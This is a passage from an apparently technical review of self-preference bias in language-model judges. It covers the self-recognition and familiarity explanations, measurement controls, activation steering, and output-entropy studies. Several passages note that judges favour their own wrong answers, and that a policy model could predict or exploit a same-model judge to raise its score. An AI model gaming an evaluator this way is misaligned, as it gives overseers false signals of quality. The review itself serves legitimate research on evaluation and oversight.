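Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Subtracting $c_{\text{exp}}$ matters because two very accurate models often agree simply by being right. The judges then marked the models' written answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key.

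Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This is partly because models that resemble a strong judge also tend to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B was 41% accurate and Llama-3.1-70B was 51% accurate.

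The familiarity view predicts this pattern, but Goel and colleagues measured what the models believed, and their similarity scores contain no information about prose. A judge without an answer key must rely on its own knowledge, so it will credit a model that makes the same mistakes.

### Is familiarity a shallow preference?

Some evidence suggests that judges that prefer predictable text are rewarding little more than a familiar style. Wataoka and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it can't see the user's surroundings, then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Ohi and colleagues found that likelihood distorted ratings of relevance and of how fully a sentence covered the data more than it distorted ratings of fluency,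 so wording can affect a judge's verdict on content, where it should matter least.

But perplexity also depends on content. If the answer to the question about Italy is "Go to Bari", the first two words keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, but the judge gives "Bari" only 0.0025. The product is again 0.001 and the perplexity 10, the same as for "Rome awaits you". "Rome awaits you" is phrased unusually, whereas "Go to Bari" makes an unusual recommendation, and the perplexity score alone doesn't show this difference.

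Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tried to isolate an answer's content from its style. They recorded how a judge would naturally answer a multiple-choice question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the correct answer and an incorrect one in the judge's style. The two versions were meant to be identical except for the words that carried the answer, and they calculated perplexity on those words alone. For example, on a question about when an action is intrinsically permissible, one version had "apart from its effects" where the other had "only because of its effects".

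The judge still tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. This may not be bias, since a judge that knows the subject should both find the right answer more probable and choose it. Perplexity also didn't fully explain the judge's choices, because at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was in English. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting did not remove every mismatch in style.

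Awuni and colleagues also found that the general similarity of two answers, as measured by a separate language model, did not predict which one a judge would support, whereas likelihood did. Their measure mixes style with meaning and may miss features such as bullet points and hedging, so this result does not rule out a role for style.

Reasoning habits can make text familiar too. When a model solves a problem in several steps, a copy of it finds each step predictable partly because it would have taken the same step. If a step is wrong, the copy may find the mistake easy to predict and fail to notice it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a result that could have this as one of its causes. On a coding benchmark, judges had to say whether a program would pass particular tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as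 likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Whether a program passes a test depends on what the code does, so style seems an unlikely explanation.

If a related judge is responding to style, a policy can raise its score by putting the same answer in its usual words, but rewording won't help much if the judge is responding to shared reasoning.

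## The view that most measured self-preference is answer quality or judge error

The recognition and familiarity views are proposed explanations for why judges overrate their own text. On the measurement view, judges do this much less than the early studies suggested, and sceptics give two arguments for this.

One argument for this view is that a fair judge can look biased because its own answers are usually better. Wataoka and colleagues' bias score had this weakness. Awuni and colleagues encountered the same problem with model families, where a common measure of favouritism correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

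The other argument is that judge error can look like self-preference. Suppose researchers control for answer quality by counting only the cases where a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. All of these cases come from questions that the judge got wrong, and it will probably judge badly on those questions too. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney", and as a judge it will prefer "Sydney" to another model's "Canberra". This looks like self-preference, but the judge would choose "Sydney" whoever had written it. A judge that guesses will choose a wrong answer over a right one half the time, whether the wrong answer is its own or another model's.

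### Subtracting an outside estimate of quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, addressed the first argument by comparing each judge with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They treated the panel's majority verdict, which they call the gold judgment, as a stand-in for quality. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the panel awards to the same answers. In their model of the judge,

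$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better the judge's own answer to prompt *x* is than the other answer, *b* is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a quality gap into a probability of winning. If the two answers are equally good, a fair judge chooses each 50% of the time, and a judge with a bias of 0.5 chooses its own 62% of the time, for a DBG score of 12 percentage points. If the judge's own answer is much better, with $\delta = 3$, the same bias only raises the rate at which the judge chooses it from 95% to 97%. A given bias therefore produces a lower score when the two models are far apart in quality, so scores from different pairs of models are hard to compare.

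The judges were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2, so no judge shared a family with a panel member. They compared answers to 500 prompts from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, translation from German and questions that invite common misconceptions. To check the panel, the researchers had people compare the answers of a large and a small Llama model to 100 instructions. People preferred the large model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel 66%. The people and the panel agreed on 74 of the 100 instructions, compared with about 54 expected by chance, given those rates. The panel was therefore more reliable for overall win rates than for single answers.

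Correcting for answer quality can reverse an apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the Llama model split the same pairs evenly. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself.

Other judges did overrate their own answers, and the small ones seemed to do so most. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and recommend them as judges.

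The second sceptical argument suggests that guessing could explain a high DBG score. A judge that guesses picks its own answers about 50% of the time, however bad they are. If the panel gave the smallest Qwen model fewer than 10% of the wins, guessing alone would produce a DBG score above 40, because the score corrects for the quality of the answers but not for the quality of the judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style. An "attractive" style lowered the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. The researchers infer that style contributes to self-preference but isn't the whole cause. In another test, they trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, which reduced each model's preference for its own answers over the other's. Both results fit the familiarity view,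 since each change should make the two models' answers more alike. But weak judges' scores may still largely reflect guessing, so it's hard to tell how much favouritism the changes removed.

### Harmful self-preference on questions with checkable answers

A panel of models can have its own biases. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for a panel by using tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

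The researchers measured harmful self-preference as a rate:

$$\text{harmful self-preference} = \frac{\text{times the judge chose its own wrong answer}}{\text{times its own answer was wrong and the other was right}}$$

They calculated this rate separately for each opponent and averaged the results.

Much of the apparent bias was accurate judgment. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often (accuracy and self-preference had correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), but they were also better judges. When only one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time.

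Yet the same model had a harmful self-preference rate of 86% on mathematics and 73% on general knowledge. A model can have high rates of both justified and harmful self-preference because the first is a share of all its votes for itself, while the second is a share of only the questions it got wrong. Suppose a model and its competitor answer 100 questions on which exactly one of them is right, and the model is right on 90. As judge, it chooses its own answer on all 90 and on 8 of the other 10. Then 90 of its 98 votes for itself are correct (92%), but its harmful self-preference rate is 8 out of 10 (80%).

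Harmful self-preference tended to rise with a model's accuracy, clearly on mathematics and general knowledge and weakly on programming. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that large models are less biased, but they averaged over all of a model's answers, and a strong model gives few wrong ones. The two findings are compatible if stronger models are wrong less often but more likely to favor their own answers when they are wrong.

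Chen, Wei and colleagues correlate harmful self-preference with accuracy, not self-recognition, so their correlations aren't evidence for or against the recognition view. The correlations also don't rebut the argument that self-preference is judge error. A strong model fails mostly on hard questions, perhaps because a wrong answer seems convincing to it. If so, it would find the same answer convincing from another model.

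### Comparing a judge's errors about itself and others

Roytburg and colleagues tested the argument from error directly. They reran four earlier studies, including both of the studies above and that of Panickssery and colleagues, with an added control. Wherever a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they swapped it for another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and asked the judge again. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer, the surplus for its own answer to question *x* is

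$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, \text{own}) - s(x, \text{other model's})$$

In the Sydney example, the judge votes for "Sydney" both times and the surplus is zero. A guessing judge also gets a surplus of about zero.

The first two columns of figures in the table show the average probability of a vote for the worse answer. The values for other models' answers follow from the paper's figures by subtraction.

| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Other models' worse answers | Surplus |
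|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General instructions | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

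The smallest Qwen model, which had the very high DBG score, was guessing. It gave every worse answer about a 50% chance, regardless of its source. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had looked almost unbiased, favoured its own worse answers by 9.2 points. Correcting for judge error reverses the two models' order on self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. In the body of their paper, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, leaving 10.4% that uncertainty doesn't explain. Their abstract is worded as if the 89.6% described the findings that stayed significant.

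That average can mislead, though. It matches the simple mean of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. In about a third of these, the judge favoured its own worse answers less than other models', so the reduction was more than 100%. These cases raise the average, making it harder to see that some judges kept a large surplus. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the control explains 63% of the original figure, not 90%.

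#### GPT-4 and the news summaries

The result for news summaries fits poorly with the recognition view, which began with the finding that GPT-4 prefers its own news summaries. On both news datasets, GPT-4 was about 20 percentage points less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written that summary than when another model had. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

But this doesn't establish that GPT-4 was biased against itself. The replacement summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The control requires only that both summaries be worse than the reference, so a replacement could be slightly worse while GPT-4's own was much worse. GPT-4 might then prefer the replacement because it was better. The comparison also uses only 59 cases from CNN and 104 from XSUM, and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse.

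#### Does the control remove too much or too little?

Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements may not be equally bad. As a check, they compared how often each judge's answers beat the reference with how often the replacement models' answers did. The two rates correlated at 0.85, so the control didn't systematically match weak judges with strong replacements. This supports the control on average but doesn't guarantee a fair match on any single question.

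The control may also remove some real bias. If a judge overrates any text that it finds easy to predict, it will overrate some of the replacements too, and that bias will be subtracted as if it were ordinary error. The surplus measures how much more a judge favors its own answers than other models' answers, so it can be zero even if the judge strongly favors familiar text. A preference for the judge's whole family could likewise disappear if the replacements came from that family. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without same-family replacements and found little difference.

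They also use entropy to argue that uncertainty plays a role. A judge's entropy is highest when it gives each answer a 50% chance and lowest when it is sure of one. On questions that the judges had got wrong, their entropy was much the same whether they were judging their own answer or a replacement, with a correlation of 0.85. But entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favors. A judge that gives its own wrong answer a 90% chance and another model's wrong answer a 10% chance has the same entropy both times, even though it strongly favors its own. The similar entropy therefore shows that the judges were about equally confident in the two cases, but they could still have been biased toward their own answers.

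The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control the benefit was inconsistent. Reasoning lowered the surplus of Qwen2.5-7B on general knowledge from 10.3 points to −4.8, but raised that of Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall but also more easily persuaded by its own line of argument.

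### Comparing equally good answers

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommend cleaning a showerhead with a plastic bag full of vinegar, and the answers differ mainly in presentation and optional tips.

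Yang and colleagues included only judges that could usually pick the better of two answers when their scores differed by at least 2.5 points, which excludes judges that guess. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer over an equally good one, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that included none of its answers. This baseline accounts for the judge's general tastes, much as Roytburg and colleagues' control does.

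They report that stronger models often showed more self-preference than weaker ones. Some were good at telling strong answers from weak ones but still favoured their own when both answers were equally good. Asking judges to compare answers on separate criteria instead of giving one overall verdict reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The method's weak point is how it defines equal answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within an "equal" pair. Some of these pairs must therefore contain one noticeably better answer. On a deliberately difficult selection of answers, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal. If a model's answers tend to be better than their scores indicate, its preference for them will look like bias.

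### Ranking the same answer with different judges

The most recent of these studies doesn't need to estimate quality at all. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. For a given answer,

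$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the author's own judge}$$

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. Because every judge ranks the same text, writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's bias score.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26) out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was nearly the same, 1.26, when the researchers removed the scoring criteria from the prompt. It was between 0.53 and 0.62 when the judges ranked simulated consultations with patients.

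Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, a win rate that would suggest strong self-preference. But the other judges also ranked it first overall, so its rank bias was only 0.97. This was nearly the maximum possible, because the other judges placed its answers at about 2.0 on average and Opus could raise them by only about one position. Ansari and colleagues argue that the size of the bias doesn't track answer quality, but this limit makes the best models hard to compare with the rest.

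#### Could judge error explain the ranks?

Random error can also produce rank bias. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so if Qwen had ranked at random, it would have shown a bias of 2.5 positions without favouring its own answers. Its actual bias was 0.32, which a little randomness could explain.

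The same explanation fails for OpenAI's models. The other judges placed GPT-5.6 Terra's answers at about 3.7, so random error would have moved them down towards 4.5. Terra itself placed them higher, at about 1.4. The other judges placed Sol's answers near the middle, where random error has little effect, but Sol placed them almost three positions higher.

Shared beliefs are harder to rule out. If Sol has an unusual opinion about a treatment, it will state that opinion in its answer and rank the answer higher for it. Ansari and colleagues' method keeps the text the same, but the judges' medical views can still differ. The researchers had not completed a physician review, so Sol could even be right and the other judges wrong.

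#### Naming the authors

Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the model's name attached to each answer. The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a drop of 0.094 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%. Claude Opus 5 was the only individual judge for which the drop was statistically significant.

Like the small effect of true labels on GPT-3.5, this counts against a simple version of the recognition view. A defender could reply that the judges recognised their answers without the names, or that seeing the names prompted them to correct for bias. Either could be true, but the models weren't asked which answers they had written. Still, hiding the names removed very little of the bias in this study.

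#### What the ranks imply about a model's sibling

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't by itself show that judges prefer the other model in their family.

Taken with the figure of 1.22, however, it gives an estimate. Let *o* be how much higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other families' judges do, and *s* the same for its sibling's answer. If the family average weights both equally,

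$$\frac{o + s}{2} = 1.27 \qquad \text{and} \qquad o - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation contains *s*/7 because the sibling is one of the seven other judges in the original measure. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 positions for *o* and 1.2 for *s*. A judge would favour its sibling's answers almost as much as its own, which suggests that most of the bias is not specific to the exact model. This result is only an average over four families, and similar medical opinions within a family could produce it.

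### How much self-preference is left

In Roytburg and colleagues' main results, excluding the news summaries, the average surplus is small, at about 5 percentage points, but it is concentrated in the stronger models. The larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.3-70B have surpluses of roughly 10 to 23 points on general knowledge, while several smaller judges have none.

Roytburg and colleagues also ran a stricter version of their test on the tasks with checkable answers, using only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. In the Sydney example, both texts would say "Sydney", so the judge's belief about the capital couldn't explain a preference for one of them. Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.4. The other eight judges didn't favour their own version, and most slightly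 favoured the other model's. For the three that did, something in the wording or the reasoning seems to matter beyond the final answer, and either recognition or familiarity could account for it.

The part of measured self-preference that sceptics attribute to answer quality or judge error can also help a policy predict its judge. A policy that is confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia can predict that a same-model judge will accept that answer, even if the judge has no bias towards its own text. With a same-family judge, the prediction works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

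The remaining surplus would help the policy mainly when its answers are compared with another model's. If GPT-5.6 Sol knew that it was also the judge of a medical benchmark, it could expect to rank about three places higher than other judges would put it, but it could not infer that its score would be high. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower than they did on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge can prefer its own answer to every rival's and still score harshly, so a policy that expects to win the comparison may overestimate its score.

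## Whether language models can recognise their own text

The recognition view fails if judges can't tell which text is theirs. In the study that introduced this view, GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries 73.5% of the time. Later results range from chance-level to near-perfect accuracy, partly because researchers have tested different things under the name "self-recognition".

### Why the tests disagree

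A model that sees two texts can use any difference between them to guess which is its own. When it sees only one, it must answer yes or no, and many models tend to give the same answer whatever the text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed each of ten models 1,000 texts, 100 of which it had written, and asked whether it was the author of each. A model that always said no would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM claimed nearly half of them.

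A model that scores below 90% accuracy may still have some ability to recognise its own text. Suppose a model labels 40% of its own texts and 20% of other texts as its own. It will be right only 76% of the time, but a text it labels as its own is more likely than average to be its own. It would also score about 25% on F1, which combines the share of its own texts that it identifies with the share of the texts it labels as its own that really are. All ten models scored below 30% on F1, so a weak ability of this kind could have gone unnoticed.

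Even a model that always answers no can pass a recognition test that compares probabilities. It succeeds when it gives "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) ran this test on a small chat model from Meta, showing it one text at a time. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the study of GPT-4.) Llama succeeded in 57% to 66% of comparisons on three datasets, and in 52% on a fourth, which is no better than guessing.

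The text that a model's own writing is compared with matters as much as the format of the test. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models the original human text and the model's own continuation, and asked which it was more likely to have written. As with the human-written news summaries in the GPT-4 study, a model can pass this test just by picking the text that sounds machine-written.

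Length can also reveal which model wrote a text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's paired tests, Llama could tell its text from other AI models' text on most datasets, but its own texts were often longer. When the researchers trimmed every text to the same length, Llama mostly lost this ability, although it could still tell its own text from human text. The researchers suggest that chat models' prose is hard to tell apart because developers train the models in similar ways.

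Llama's chat model and its base model, which was trained only to predict text, both used length to identify their own writing. The base model attributed the longer text to someone else, while the chat model correctly attributed it to itself. The chat model may therefore have learned something true about how it writes, so using length isn't necessarily cheating. But a judge that relies on length will fail when another model writes just as much.

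### When models choose the best answer instead

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them recognise themselves. One question asked for an imaginary entity with three unique powers, which has no correct answer but might reveal the answering model's tastes. All the models answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers then removed answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five, shown in varying orders.

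To compare results across different numbers of options, the researchers assumed that a model gives each answer a random score and picks the highest. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, except that the model's own answer has a mean of *X*. With two options,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A model that finds its own answer 60% of the time among two has an *X* of about 0.36, so it should find it about 29% of the time among five, where guessing would give 20%. For many of the models, the three versions of the test gave similar values once the researchers had converted them in this way.

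When asked to pick their own answer from two options, some models were right more than 50% of the time, but others were right well below 50% of the time, which guessing can't explain. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. Weaker models consistently attributed stronger models' answers to themselves. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

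This supports the earlier objection that a model may label the answer it rates best as its own. On a few questions, some models did identify their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because the model had opened with a stock phrase, refused to answer or used unusual formatting. But the models did no better on questions they had written themselves, so there was no sign that they could predict what would make their answers recognisable.

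In a second test, Bai and colleagues asked each model to pick a text's author from a list of all ten candidates. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. These scores cover texts by all ten candidates, so they measure more than self-recognition. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, which gives exactly 10% whether or not it could recognise its own text.

On the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which had written 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, several models associated good prose with a few "top-tier" developers. As with the security questions, the models seem to have inferred the author from how good they judged the text to be.

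Some failures involved confusion about model names. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake entry because it believed no such model had been released. GLM, when asked who it was, said Claude half the time. A model with this confusion could recognise its own style and still pick the wrong name. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that it would rather say no than claim a text without being certain.

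They conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference. I think this is right for recognition that a model can report, since a judge that attributes its own work to a competitor can't be favouring it as its own. However, a judge could respond to a sign of authorship that it can't report, and detecting that would require evidence other than its answers.

### Signs of authorship inside the model

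As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a human, that Llama had attributed correctly. They subtracted Llama's average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own texts. The difference defines a direction, and researchers can shift a model's activations in that direction while it runs.

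Pushing Llama along this direction at around layer 16, in the middle of the network, made it claim to have written every text, and pushing it the other way made it deny writing any of them. Removing the direction lowered the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%. The push also worked when the researchers applied it only to the tokens of the text Llama was judging, so it affected how Llama read the text as well as its final answer. Pushing Llama towards claiming authorship didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions.

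The direction therefore influences claims of authorship, but it may represent the broader idea "this sounds like an assistant" rather than "Llama wrote this". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. This roughly matches the difference between what chat assistants are trained to write and what they are trained to avoid.

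Ackerman and Panickssery also tested whether Llama was choosing the text it found easier to predict, which is how the familiarity view would explain recognition. On one dataset, Llama's own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, so this strategy would have been almost perfectly accurate. Llama was less accurate than that, and the correlation between its choices and perplexity did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison. At least for this model, familiarity alone does not explain explicit claims of authorship.

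*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to turn such internal signs into correct answers. The three models tested, with about 8 billion parameters, averaged 39% to 49% on single texts, but their activations differed depending on who had written the text. The researchers used labelled examples to find one set of directions most characteristic of a model's own text and another most characteristic of another author's. They assigned each new text to whichever set captured more of its activations, then edited the activations so that the model gave the matching answer.

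Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen3-8B, 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for a DeepSeek model. The gain depended on the source of the other text. Qwen3-8B reached 99.5% against human text and 94% against ChatGPT's, but only 66% against Llama's.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe this as awakening a hidden ability. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests, because an outside procedure with labelled examples made every decision and the edit only made the model state those decisions. Qwen's activations also separated human text from ChatGPT's, neither of which Qwen wrote. When the researchers asked Qwen whether it had written a text, its activations separated its own text from others' more clearly and human text from ChatGPT's less clearly, which is a better sign of self-recognition. But they judged this from a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which can distort distances.

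### Output entropy and implicit recognition

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition without asking the model anything. They measured its *output entropy*, which is how uncertain it is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and $p_v$ is the probability the model gives that token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives 50% to each of two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another has an entropy of 0.06 nats.

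Output entropy is related to perplexity, but it depends only on how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are, whereas perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the tokens that appeared. If the model confidently predicts tokens that do not appear, its output entropy is low and its perplexity is high.

#### The five-by-five comparison

Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" Each model then read all five sets of answers as if they were its own side of a conversation. This gives 25 average entropies, one for each combination of author and reader.

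Every reader had its lowest entropy on its own answers, and this result depends on the match between reader and author. Differences in overall entropy between readers can't explain it, because the comparison is between different authors with the same reader. One author writing more predictably can't explain it either. If Llama's answers had been more formulaic, for example, all five readers should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

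For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the effect also appeared when the researchers put the answers in the user's turn or removed the conversation format, but it was largest when the answers were in the assistant's turn. Llama's base model showed almost no difference between the chat model's answers and those of other models.

#### Size and training

Models with about 2 billion parameters were as uncertain on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly more so. In larger models, uncertainty was lower on their own text, and the difference grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters. This is equivalent to having 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens to choose from ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ and $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$).

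Part of the trend may come from the study's design, because the researchers compared each model's own text with text by the five large models, whatever the model's size. A 2-billion-parameter model probably writes less coherent answers than a much larger model, which could raise the smaller model's entropy on its own text and hide an effect.

G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo-3 32B, an open model with checkpoints from several stages of training. The base model showed no difference in certainty between its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo was more certain on its own text only when it appeared in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere, it was less certain on its own text than on other models'. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it was more certain on its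 own text in every format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap.

The first two methods don't train a model on answers it writes during training. G. and Lindsey found it surprising that these methods were enough to produce the effect. The result also complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation that a chat model recognises its writing because it was exposed to its own outputs during training.

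#### Does lower entropy amount to recognition?

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to a token before it appeared. They added a single token to a fixed context and measured the entropy before and after. The relationship was roughly linear:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Here *H* and *H′* are the entropies before and after the new token, *S* is its surprise, and *a* is how strongly the model responds. A token that is less surprising than expected makes the model more certain about what comes next. If the token is exactly as surprising as expected, *S* equals *H* and the relative change in entropy is $\beta$. On web text $\beta$ was close to zero, but in the chat format it was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after tokens that were as surprising as expected.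 Pushing activations towards the pattern for low surprise also lowered the entropy, which suggests that surprise is a cause of the change in entropy.

A model could be more certain on its own text because that text is predictable to it, without recognising who wrote it. On this reading, implicit recognition is very close to the familiarity view, and a judge that favoured text for this reason would be responding to predictability.

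Another of their results suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They gave Llama conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by Llama or by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The activation patterns that tracked entropy and surprise lay in almost unrelated directions in the two cases, as if Llama were in a different state when it read its own text. But the small model's answers differ from Llama's in more than authorship, and those other differences may have contributed to the result. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how a model recognises its own text, and that the models they tested are well behind the current frontier.

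### What a model can report about its own answer

Recognition is explicit when a model can state that a text is its own. G. and Lindsey tested this with prefills, words that someone else places at the start of the model's answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct appears to choose a topic before it writes anything. When they asked it 50 times to think of a food and explain why the food was interesting, its choices were much less varied than the base model's. When they began its answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the user had asked about haggis.

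They then told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it after it answered whether this had happened. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

To see what this verdict depended on, the researchers replaced Llama's stored activations for the user's question with those from a question that matched the prefill. In the haggis example, they replaced the activations for a request to choose a food with those for a question about haggis. The answer stayed the same, and the swap worked even when they made it just before Llama assessed the answer. The probability Llama assigned to "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. Llama was apparently comparing the answer with a stored intention.

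They also split the effect of the swap into the part along the directions for entropy and surprise and the rest. The first part alone did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. Llama's explicit report therefore used a different mechanism from the implicit one.

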